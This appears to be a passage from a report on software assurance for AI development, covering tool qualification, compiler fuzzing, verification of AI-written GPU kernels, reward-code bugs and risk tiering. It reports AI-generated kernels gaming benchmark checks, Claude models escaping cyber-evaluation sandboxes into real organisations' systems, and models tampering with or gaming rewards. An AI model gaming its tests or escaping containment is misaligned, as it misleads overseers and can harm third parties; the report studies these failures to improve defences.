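Plumbline's records contain much of what a qualification file needs. According to Bagnara, the ISO 26262 process requires a description of the tool and its environment, known malfunctions and workarounds, evaluation results and an independent review.

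| Part of the file | What Plumbline provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version, configuration and environment | Exact framework version, software image and dependencies | Larger clusters |
| Intended use | Tested settings and kinds of data | The harm that a fault could cause |
| Evidence of correct operation | A result for each check, linked to a release of Plumbline | Results for layers without a reference |
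| Known malfunctions | 61 diagnosed problems, each with a fix or workaround | A duty to warn users about new ones |
| Review | Human confirmation of each problem | An assessor from outside Amazon |

NVIDIA publishes records that look more like such a file. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 20B* lists the exact command for each tested task, the expected result and the date of the last successful test. It labels one import method unverified. In one export test, all 20,914,757,184 values matched the reference bit for bit. A separate training run, started from the imported model, had an initial loss of 2.13, which makes a transposed matrix very unlikely. These records would help an auditor repeat the tests, but they don't connect any test to a safety requirement.

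Formal files can contain much less technical evidence. exida's *ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* (2025) is an eight-page assessment of a set of programs for managing safety requirements and analysing failures. It rates most of their uses TCL1, mainly because a committee of people reviews the output. The company that made the programs and the one that assessed them both belong to exida. The assessment covers version "2.5+", which seems to include later versions the assessors hadn't yet seen. Plumbline's tests are far more demanding, but exida's document explains what could go wrong with each program and why someone would notice.

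That explanation would be hard to write for Plumbline without a measured detection rate. exida defines high confidence in error detection, or TD1, as at least a 90% chance of catching an error. Plumbline's comparisons found 29 of 32 silent problems first, which is 91%. But those 32 are only the problems Amazon found, and nobody knows how many it missed. An auditor would need results from planted faults, including small ones, before accepting a TD1 rating for the training stack.

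The auditor would also want to know what happens to the problems a scan finds. Ferrous Systems promises to fix any bug that customers find in its compiler or explain how to work around it. Amazon or the software's developers have fixed or reported 42 of the 61 problems in the public projects, including eight that Amazon was the first to raise. But the volunteers and companies behind those projects have made no similar promise to Amazon, so its teams have to track the remaining problems themselves.

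## AI agents that find compiler bugs and write kernels

An AI agent already runs most of Amazon's checks on new models. If agents can also find compiler bugs and prove kernels correct, assurance should become much cheaper. But AI also writes a growing share of the code that needs checking, so the overall effect depends on whether AI's capacity to check code grows faster than the amount of code it writes.

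### Forty miscompiled programs in three days

Justin Lebar has worked on machine-learning compilers at Google, Waymo and OpenAI. In January 2026, Lebar and OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a fuzzer for part of LLVM, the open-source compiler framework that Rust and AMD's GPU compiler use. The fuzzer found five bugs in a few weeks. In May, Lebar tried the same method on ptxas, which turns NVIDIA's intermediate language PTX into machine instructions, and expected a handful of bugs after weeks of work. Writing for SemiAnalysis, Lebar reports finding 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled in the first three days, and a total of about 80 after another week. Some of the miscompilations probably share a cause, but many involve fairly ordinary sequences of instructions.

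The fuzzer detects wrong results by differential testing. It generates a random program, compiles it, and checks that the compiled program behaves the same as the original, usually by running both. A difference reveals a miscompilation only if the language defines one correct result. If a program reads uninitialized memory, for example, the two versions can differ without any compiler bug. The fuzzer therefore has to avoid such programs, and the AI worked out by itself which instruction sequences were safe.

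The AI also took over the tedious part of fuzzing a closed-source compiler. Fuzzers tend to find the same bug repeatedly. An engineer can fix a bug in LLVM and carry on, but only NVIDIA can fix ptxas, so someone has to change the fuzzer to avoid each bug it finds. The AI made those changes and reduced each failing program to a minimal example, often spending an hour or more on it. Lebar never read the fuzzer's code and attributes the improvement since January to a newer OpenAI model.

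An assessor could accept the findings without trusting this unread code, because the failing programs are in a public repository, FuzzX, and anyone can run them. A run that found no bugs would be harder to use as evidence, because the assessor would need to know which instructions the fuzzer generates and which it now avoids.

### Agents that read the source code

When the fuzzers slowed down, Lebar had Claude run 50 agents at a time to look for bugs in LLVM's source code. The agents reported a bug every four minutes in the part that generates code for AMD's GPUs, and nearly two a minute in the part for ordinary PC processors. They had shown no sign of slowing when Lebar stopped them, by which point the run had cost more than $10,000 in an afternoon.

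The agents' reports are less reliable than the fuzzer's findings. Each fuzzer finding is backed by two programs with different results, while an agent's report rests only on its judgment that some code looks wrong, which is sometimes mistaken. The agents' bugs were also less severe on average. Lebar had checked only about 30 of them when the article appeared. At two reports a minute, an hour of searching produces 120 reports, which would take an engineer 60 hours to check if each took half an hour.

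Lebar thought one of the 30 bugs was serious enough to justify the expense. Because of it, LLVM could turn an atomic store into two ordinary ones. An atomic store writes a number in a single step, so another thread can read only the old number or the new one. Suppose a 64-bit counter goes from 4,294,967,295 to 4,294,967,296. The lower half of its bits changes from all ones to all zeros, and the upper half changes from 0 to 1. A thread that reads the counter between the two stores could get 0.

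Lebar expects such a split to be harmless 99% of the time and to corrupt data the rest of the time. It would be hard to find with a fuzzer, because a single-threaded program gives the same result with or without the split. Reading the code can reveal a fault that depends on timing, with no need to reproduce that timing.

### Bug hunting compared with qualification

The fuzzing took a few days and cost about $1,000 at pay-per-use prices. On 1 June, four days after the article appeared, Lebar added that a new Claude model and a new mode of Claude Code were much better at filtering out minor bugs. Lebar estimated that the cost per medium- or high-severity bug had fallen to perhaps a fifth of what it had been, with "very large error bars".

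Even the $10,000 search costs far less than Ferrocene's first qualification, generously estimated at €6 million. But it costs about twice as much as the ten working days that Slotosch and colleagues assume for a user with a ready-made kit, if an engineer costs €100,000 a year.

A bug hunt produces a list of failures, but it doesn't show how many bugs remain or whether the tool is fit for a particular use. The list still helps a team seeking qualification, because ISO 26262 requires a record of known malfunctions. Each failing program can also become a permanent test for later versions, which would strengthen a delta qualification.

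A long list of bugs also creates work, because a supplier has to decide whether each one affects its product and someone has to fix the compiler. AMD had fixed five of the bugs Lebar found by late May. The 80 programs also weaken any argument for ptxas based on its history of use.

### More code than people can review

Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the filing. These figures measure volume and don't show how much of the code belongs to the training and serving stack.

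Human review can't grow at that rate. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. Reviewing a day's work would have taken 20 minutes. At 45 times the volume, it would take 15 hours.

Reviewers in safety-critical work also assume that the author understands the code and can explain it later. An agent usually doesn't remember why it added something like Anthropic's workaround for the missing token, unless someone recorded the reason. Recording reasons and linking requirements to tests therefore matter more when an agent writes the code, although agents can also do much of that paperwork.

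A laboratory could use AI reviewers, but they also make mistakes. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes work at the Japanese company Sakana AI to tune language models to recognise faulty kernels. The models were right in 82% of cases for compilation errors, 80% for memory errors and 73% for numerical errors, on sets of 30 kernels where guessing would score about 50%. If one kernel in ten is faulty, a reviewer that is right 80% of the time would catch 80 of the 100 faulty kernels in a batch of 1,000, miss 20, and reject 180 sound ones. Newer models should do better. A reviewer based on the same model that wrote the kernel may still miss the same faults, so it is hard to call the review independent.

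If serious bugs increase in proportion to the amount of code, an engineer's output now contains 45 times as many, by Anthropic's figure. With Lebar's reduction in the cost per bug to a fifth, finding the same share of them would cost roughly nine times as much. But the code took about two years to grow that much, while Lebar's cost fell within days of a single model release. Finding bugs may therefore get cheaper faster than code accumulates, but the reduction doesn't apply to the time people spend judging reports and approving fixes.

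Commercial pressure also favours faster change. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

### Why laboratories write their own kernels

Custom kernels are a small part of the stack by lines of code, but they do most of its arithmetic. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) cites an NVIDIA result in which software improvements alone made a training benchmark 27% faster in a year on the same 512 GPUs. A 27% speedup cuts training time by 21%, which would save about $210 million on a $1 billion run.

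New chips can force developers to rewrite kernels. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have a special 512-column memory for matrix multiplication. The official kernel that calculates gradients for Mamba-3, an alternative to the usual attention layers, needed 544 columns at its normal speed setting and failed to compile. The software then used a fallback that was 38.7 times slower, according to a bug report cited in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026).

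Frontier laboratories don't publish how often they change their kernels. A fast kernel usually suits a particular chip, number format and range of tensor sizes, so a change to any of these can require a new version. AI agents produce many more versions as they search for faster ones. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) examines one AI-written kernel that had been through 13 rounds of optimisation. Sakana AI's public archive contains about 30,000 kernels, according to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026). AMD's *GEAK V3* describes agents that now optimise kernels across whole code repositories.

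Developers usually test such kernels against PyTorch. *KernelBench* (2025) established the common format, in which a model receives an operation written in PyTorch and has to write a faster kernel. AI-written kernels beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks, on average, when the benchmark appeared. The test runs both versions on a few random inputs of one fixed size. In the usual setting that Shah and Shrestha describe, a result *k* passes against a reference value *r* if

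|*k* − *r*| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |*r*|

If the correct value is 0.005, a kernel can return 0 and still pass. If every output of a task is that small, a kernel could pass without doing the calculation.

### How generated kernels beat the test

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes and improves GPU kernels. The company said the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. The newsletter Import AI (2025) soon reported that some of the kernels were bogus and that a Twitter user had examined them.

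Some had exploited the way the checking code used memory. *KernelBench v0.1*, from the benchmark's creators at Scaling Intelligence Lab, explains that the test calculates the correct answer with PyTorch, and the GPU then reuses the memory holding that answer for the new kernel's output. A kernel that does nothing leaves the correct answer in place, so it passes the comparison and appears extremely fast.

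Sakana AI apologised and said it had strengthened its checking code and was revising its results, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. In the revised work, Lange and colleagues found kernels with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. After they excluded every task with loopholes that allowed this, the average speedup fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times.

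The weakness was in the comparison with PyTorch's answers. Those answers were correct throughout, so a better reference wouldn't have helped. Ordinary tests are designed for accidental bugs, which rarely match a gap in the tests. But a search that keeps the fastest kernel to pass will favour any kernel that exploits such a gap, because skipping work is the easiest way to save time. The test therefore has to be more thorough when the search tries more candidates.

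### What stricter tests reveal

Sakana AI's revised benchmark varies the inputs and starting conditions, and tests gradients as well as ordinary outputs. Models still found new shortcuts. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test used only non-negative inputs, which ReLU leaves unchanged. When the kernel detected an input of the test's size, it returned that input unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 374 times.

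Zhang, Yu and colleagues added hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, which affected 11.6% of the problems. They also made the speed comparison fairer by switching on a faster arithmetic mode in PyTorch that most users would have on. Together, the changes reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 times to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of that drop came from switching on the faster mode. The models had to write each kernel without feedback, unlike the agents that laboratories use.

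Shah and Shrestha examined 2,638 kernels that another system's tests had accepted. Some of their checks need no numerical tolerance. One runs the kernel five times and requires byte-identical outputs. Another puts invalid numbers and infinities into the input and checks that they appear in the right places in the output. They found that 1,043 kernels (39.5%) were faulty regardless of the tolerance chosen.

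The 39.5% figure depends heavily on the test for invalid numbers and infinities. Without that test, the share falls to 8.7%. An author may never have meant a kernel to handle such inputs, and these kernels came from a set of training examples, so 39.5% doesn't measure the failure rate of kernels in use. But mishandling invalid numbers is more serious in training than it looks. ByteDance's software checks for them as a sign of trouble, and a kernel that replaces them with ordinary numbers would make that check useless.

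Shah and Shrestha cite an experiment in which carefully fitted tolerances raised detection from 73% to 82% of faulty cases, but also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct ones. Varying the sizes and inputs, and using a more precise reference, can help more than tightening tolerances alone. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested 24 kernels this way and caught all nine faulty ones without rejecting any of the 15 correct ones. Sarkar had planted the nine faults, so the method may do worse on faults nobody anticipated.

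Frontier laboratories are likely to need the most difficult kernels. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six models on operations from real workloads. All six passed every test on the nine easiest operations, but on a merged mixture-of-experts kernel that uses 8-bit numbers, they passed only 22% of the tests on average. Some passing answers called an existing kernel from the chip's vendor. This is cheating on a benchmark but often sensible in production, because the vendor's kernel may have had more testing.

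Human-written GPU code has bugs too. cuFuzz, a fuzzer from NVIDIA researcher Ibn Ziad and colleagues, found 43 previously unknown bugs in 14 programs, 19 of them in commercial libraries.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input, which removes the gaps a search could exploit. Until recently, proving even one kernel correct took too much expert time to be practical. AI agents can now write the proofs, and a small program checks each step and rejects any proof with a mistake, so nobody has to trust the agent.

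*LARK* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) applies this to kernels in PTX, CUDA and AMD's language HIP. Once for each of these languages, people use Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to define what each GPU operation does, and they test the definitions on real chips. LARK then uses fixed code to translate a kernel into these definitions, and AI agents try to prove that the kernel gives the same result as a PyTorch specification.

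The proof has three parts. LARK first shows that no two threads can use the same memory at the same time if one of them is writing. An agent then divides the kernel into meaningful segments, such as one pass through a loop, and proves that the division hasn't changed the program. Finally, agents prove that the segments together compute what the PyTorch version computes.

The first part matters when, for example, a kernel is missing a barrier. In a matrix multiplication, 32 threads copy a block of numbers into shared memory, multiply it, and then copy in the next block. A barrier makes every thread wait until the others have finished reading. Without it, a fast thread could overwrite numbers that a slower one still needs. The kernel may pass every test on today's chips because the threads happen to stay in step. LARK rejects the kernel and identifies the two threads that could collide.

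Browne and colleagues took a different approach to rounding, which changes what their proofs establish.

| | LARK | Browne and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Exact numbers, no rounding | 32-bit numbers with rounding |
| Parallel threads | Proves that they don't interfere, then proves the result | Proves the result for a sequential version and checks the threads separately |
| Kernels attempted | 12 single operations, 5 combined ones and 10 from public projects | 30 KernelBench tasks |
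| Fully verified | 10 of 12 in PTX, 5 of 5 and 9 of 10 | 22 with Claude Opus 5, 11 with GPT-5.6 |
| Published cost | $73 per proof with the model GLM 5.3 | 9 hours for all 30 attempts with Opus 5, 14 with GPT-5.6 |

The $73 per proof includes failed attempts at the single operations. A cheaper model cost $39 per proof but could prove only the simplest kernels. The combined operations needed a stronger model, with a spending limit of up to $200 each. At $73 per proof, a laboratory with 1,000 kernels could prove all of them for $73,000, or repeat the work every week for $3.8 million a year. A frontier developer can afford this, so the limited range of kernels the method can handle is a bigger obstacle than the price.

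The ten public kernels that LARK checked came from projects such as vLLM. Zhang, Nie and colleagues had to adapt them first, which slightly changed the meaning of nine, for example by treating a 64-bit index as 32 bits. The proofs apply to the adapted versions. LARK rejected the tenth kernel because one thread could read a value while another was writing it. The kernel discards that value, so the fault is harmless at present and testing the output could not reveal it. LARK also rejected all 42 kernels in which the researchers had planted a fault.

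The AI's judgments were much less reliable than the proofs. One agent decided whether to continue a failing proof, and in 11 of 20 reviews a second agent disagreed with its decision to stop. Such errors can waste money but can't get a faulty kernel accepted.

LARK does not account for rounding, so it would accept a kernel that added ten thousand ones in a 16-bit format and got 2,048. Browne and colleagues' checker could detect that kind of error, and it rejected a ReLU kernel that returned negative zero where PyTorch returns positive zero. But their specification also fixes the order of additions. A fast kernel that splits a sum among threads will usually round differently, so it would fail even if it were accurate enough. They chose tasks that their software could translate, and were not trying to produce fast kernels.

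LARK also cannot yet handle the fastest kernels. It does not support bf16 or 8-bit numbers, or the asynchronous operations that let recent NVIDIA chips load data while they calculate. Zhang, Nie and colleagues say that supporting such features requires new definitions or new parts of the proof software, but not a new method. People have to write and check those definitions, so a laboratory's newest kernels would be the last to get proofs.

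A proof about PTX code also doesn't cover the final translation into machine code by ptxas, a compiler that Lebar found had miscompiled 80 programs. A laboratory would still have to test each compiled kernel in its own configurations.

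## A flipped reward sign and a misconfigured sandbox: which components matter most

Proofs and bug hunts have concentrated on compilers and kernels, but two serious failures in AI development came from much smaller components. OpenAI's reward code had a wrong sign in 2019, and test environments that Anthropic used in 2026 had an open network connection. Both failures support risk-tiered assurance, which applies the strictest checks to the components whose failure would do the most harm and be the least noticeable.

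### The reward with the wrong sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People compared four continuations at a time and chose the best. The researchers used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score any text, and then trained GPT-2 to write text with high scores.

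A language model trained only to raise a score can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from ordinary language. For an input *x* and an output *y*, the reward was

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*))

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *π* is the probability the model in training gives the output, and *ρ* is the probability the original model gives it. The penalty is large when training has made an output much more likely than it used to be, and the constant *β* sets the penalty's strength.

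When the team reorganised its code, a bug flipped the sign of the reward. That flip alone would usually have produced incoherent text, because it would also have turned the penalty into a bonus. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty itself, and the two flips apparently cancelled, so the penalty still worked.

| Output | Score *r* | Penalty | Correct reward | Everything flipped | Only the score flipped |
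|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful prose | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Offensive prose | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |

Cheerful prose receives the highest reward when the signs are correct. Gibberish receives the highest reward if every sign flips, and fluent offensive prose does if only the score's sign flips. Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening was. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

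Automatic monitoring for crashes or invalid numbers would have found nothing wrong. If the program logged the number it was maximising, that number would have appeared to improve steadily. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. With one, any labeller who saw something badly wrong could have stopped the training.

A test before training would have taken even less effort. An engineer could run one cheerful and one offensive text through the complete reward code and check that the cheerful one scores higher. Rounding hardly matters because the test only checks which score is higher. The test would have to call the same function as the training program, because the reward model was sound and the error came after it. Testing the penalty takes more care because the two models are identical at the start of training, so the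 penalty is zero. The engineer would need a deliberately altered model to check the penalty's sign.

### The sandbox with an open connection

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can carry out cyberattacks by having it attack a fictional target inside a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be sealed off from other systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had reached the internet during three such tests and gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems.

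The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments, had left the connection open. Nobody had checked every route to the internet beforehand or monitored the logs in real time. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for such cases, but only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic was able to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

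That search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for an outside review. The isolation had therefore failed about six months before anyone at Anthropic knew. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation. It also wants prompts to forbid internet access instead of saying there is none, since that claim can be false.

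The verification can be simple. A small program on each machine in the exercise tries to contact an outside address, and the exercise starts only if every attempt fails. This check takes seconds and has a clear result, but it would not have stopped the escape at OpenAI, where the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. To find weaknesses of that kind, testers have to try to break out of the sandbox themselves.

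In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised that view in September, after finding that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. These conclusions are compatible, because a sandbox is meant to limit the damage when a model behaves badly.

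### Four questions for ranking a component

The two failures suggest four questions for deciding how to check a component.

**How much harm could its failure do?** This question is broader than tool impact in ISO 26262, which concerns only errors in the product. An AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, whereas a car's compiler can't hurt anyone until the car is on the road. The open connection did harm during a test, whatever its effect on the finished model. It also matters whether the developer can undo the harm. OpenAI could repeat its training run, but a laboratory can't make stolen weights secret again.

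**Would a later stage notice?** Anyone who read the output of the 2019 model could see that something was wrong. No later stage checked whether the sandbox had been sealed, so the fault lasted for months. For decisions such as whether to release a system, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) similarly recommends asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone detects it.

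**Is the component small enough to specify?** The requirements for the reward sign ("the cheerful text must score higher") and the sandbox ("no machine can reach the internet") each fit on one line. Nobody could specify a whole training framework that briefly.

**How often must the component change?** Evidence about a frozen component remains valid until the component changes. If it changes every day, only an automatic test can keep the evidence up to date.

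The harm a fault could cause and the chance of detecting it determine how much assurance a component needs. The component's size and rate of change determine which method is practical, so the answers shouldn't be added together. A small component that rarely changes can have a full qualification file. One that changes often needs a test that blocks any faulty change. If nobody can specify a component completely, engineers have to check its outputs and limit the damage it can do.

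In the table below, a first-tier component needs a written requirement, tests linked to it, a rule that nothing proceeds until those tests pass, and a reviewer from outside the team. A second-tier component needs automated output checks and a list of known faults. The ratings are judgements, and another laboratory could reasonably choose different ones.

| Component | Possible harm | Would a later stage notice? | Small enough to specify? | How often it changes | Tier |
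|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward computation | High | Sometimes, after training | The code, but not a learned reward model | Often | First |
| Training-data filters | Medium to high | Rarely | Exact exclusions, but not judgements about content | With each data set | Second |
| Sandbox network isolation | High | Rarely | Yes | With each test environment | First |
| Monitoring and logging coverage | High | Rarely | Yes, as a list of what to record | With each new system | First |
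| Safety classifiers in serving | High | Sometimes | The routing to them, but not their judgements | Often | First for routing, second for judgements |
| Identity of the model tested and the model served | High | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | First |
| Access control on weights | Very high | Often too late | Mostly | Occasionally | First |
| Compilers and kernels | Medium to high | Usually for large errors, rarely for small ones | Partly | Daily | Second |
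| Checkers | Depends on what they check | Rarely | Usually | Rarely | Same as what they check |

Even an excellent monitor can't detect misbehaviour in activity that it doesn't cover.

The model's identity is the easiest of these to check. A laboratory can compare a fingerprint of the weights it tested with a fingerprint of the weights it serves. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) notes that existing software-signing tools largely leave out where a model's data came from and how the model has changed. Matching weights are also not enough, because the serving software and its settings affect the answers. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving systems gave users worse answers even though the weights were sound.

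### Why reward computation is in the first tier

The reward determines what behaviour training reinforces, so a mistake in it can affect much of what a model learns. Anthropic demonstrated this by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments that it could cheat. Each environment consisted of a task and the code that scored the model's attempt. In later simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked simulated systems belonging to others and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment involved exploitable rewards rather than a flipped sign, but both faults reward the wrong behaviour.

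Later stages don't always reveal such faults. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This happened in about 8% of the episodes of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards. The error had also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

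Rewarding a model's reasoning can teach it to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions. Nothing crashes, and the answers may be as good as before. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the model's reasoning.

OpenAI has also accidentally graded its models' reasoning and found no clear sign of harm. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts that finding. The reviewer estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

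A change in the reasoning alone must not change the reward. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* proposes testing this by altering the reasoning in sampled episodes and recalculating the reward. It also suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that none of the 100 samples is faulty is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000.

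Inspection by hand works badly for rarer faults. Redwood Research notes that an earlier, separate error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a reviewer who read 100 samples would have about a 1% chance of finding the fault, and would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. An automated test of every environment is therefore more reliable than inspecting a random sample.

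Redwood Research guesses that a dependable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. Redwood is an outsider and calls this estimate speculation, but a frontier developer could easily spare even ten times as much work.

Qualification is hard mainly because the tools change so quickly. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to production environments for about a month. It wrote a specification for rewards and environments, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to be recertified before use. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

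This is close to tool qualification at a frontier laboratory, including a configuration freeze. The main difference is that Anthropic assessed its own work. The freeze was practical because it covered only one part of the stack. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training.

A specification also can't guarantee that the reward is a good one. First-tier tests would catch a wrong sign but not a badly chosen goal. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. Among other things, the model was gaming a reward for honesty by piling on disclaimers, and the code may have calculated that reward exactly as intended.

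### Why compilers and kernels are in the second tier

A faulty compiler or kernel can ruin a training run or make a service unreliable, as the XLA fault did for some of Anthropic's users. But most numerical errors have no particular connection to harmful behaviour. The reversed reward in 2019 pushed the model towards the text that people rated worst, whereas a kernel that rounds incorrectly is more likely to make a model somewhat less capable. Exceptions include kernel faults that affect the reward calculation or a safety classifier's output. The potential harm from faulty compilers and kernels is therefore medium to high.

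Errors in compilers and kernels can also be caught at more of the later stages. Large errors show up in the loss or in the quality of the answers. If a smaller error makes the trained model less safe, the laboratory's safety tests may reveal it, because they examine the model that the faulty software produced. No later stage would catch an open sandbox in this way. The argument fails if the safety tests run on different serving software from what users get, and a laboratory with weak tests should rate compilers and kernels higher.

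Engineers can specify many single operations, but not every way a compiler might combine them, and the code changes daily. Full qualification would therefore take the most work here and be the hardest to keep up to date. Comparisons with a reference, as in TTrace and Plumbline, are a better use of effort. A laboratory can also move individual kernels into the first tier, and those that its reward code and safety classifiers depend on are good candidates.

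### What the first tier can borrow from aviation

Engineers usually rate hardware by how often it fails at random. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that software doesn't wear out, so safety standards instead require more rigorous techniques as the risk rises. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that this means using different methods, not just more of the everyday ones.

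The most critical aircraft functions must fail less than once in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, which would take one machine more than 340,000 years. Because that is impractical, they need designs simple enough to reason about completely. The same applies to components in the first tier.

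Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a guard, a small and thoroughly checked component that monitors a larger one while it runs. This works when a result is easier to check than to produce. For example, a laboratory can put a separate barrier around the sandbox that blocks all outgoing traffic, even though it can't prove that a model will never try to reach the internet. Anthropic has now set its computing clusters to block such traffic by default. The barrier should be independent of the sandbox's configuration, because otherwise one mistake could open both.

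Aviation's record also shows the limits of such methods. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check the software against its requirements. Developers do this checking mainly through code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. The software-related accidents came from wrong or missing requirements. In the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control system, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

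Aviation has learned to prevent failures like the reversed reward and the open sandbox, where the developers knew what they wanted but the software or its configuration did something else. Ordinary tests could have caught both. The honesty reward is more like the aircraft accidents, because the requirement itself was inadequate.

### Grading the audit as well as the component

An outsider also has to judge whether the laboratory has put the right components in the first tier. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit of an AI company provides. The levels therefore complement a ranking of components.

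| Level | Typical length | What the audit could find | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Careless practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
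| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, not yet feasible. Their best guess is that AAL-3 could be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if major investment begins soon.

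An AAL-1 audit would probably have missed the open sandbox, because the auditors examine one AI system over a few weeks and accept much of the company's account without checking it. AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's evaluations, so they could have found the open connection if the sample had included an affected exercise and they had checked the network. They also confirm that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed, which covers the identity row in the ranking table.

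The ranking could make such an audit more useful. An auditor who starts with the first tier would always look at the sandbox settings, which a random sample of everything a laboratory does would rarely include.

### The boundary is hard to draw

There may be no short list of critical components, because anything that touches the weights might affect safety. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that after a leading reward model was trained on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area, its preferences reversed in seven other areas. Bad data can therefore have the same effect as the wrong sign, even if every line of code is correct. The data, the labelling tool and the software that loads the labellers' answers might all belong in the first tier.

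A ranking is useful even without a sharp boundary, because the laboratory must choose where to direct its limited effort. A good test on a small component can also catch faults that began elsewhere. If the laboratory repeats the test with the cheerful and offensive texts whenever it retrains the reward model, the test will reveal a reversal regardless of whether the data, the code or a kernel caused it. The test should include many subjects, since it can reveal a reversal only in the preferences it checks.

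The greater danger is drawing the boundary too narrowly, which Bloomfield and Rushby name as a cause of failure in complex systems. The 2026 incidents took place in another company's environment, so a list that covered only software on Anthropic's own machines would have left out the component that failed.

### Small components rest on large ones

A reward function may be only a few lines long, but it runs on a framework, a compiler and an operating system. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) maps a typical AI system built from 48 open-source projects, with shared infrastructure supporting the software for data, training and deployment. Nobody has qualified most of this software for this use.

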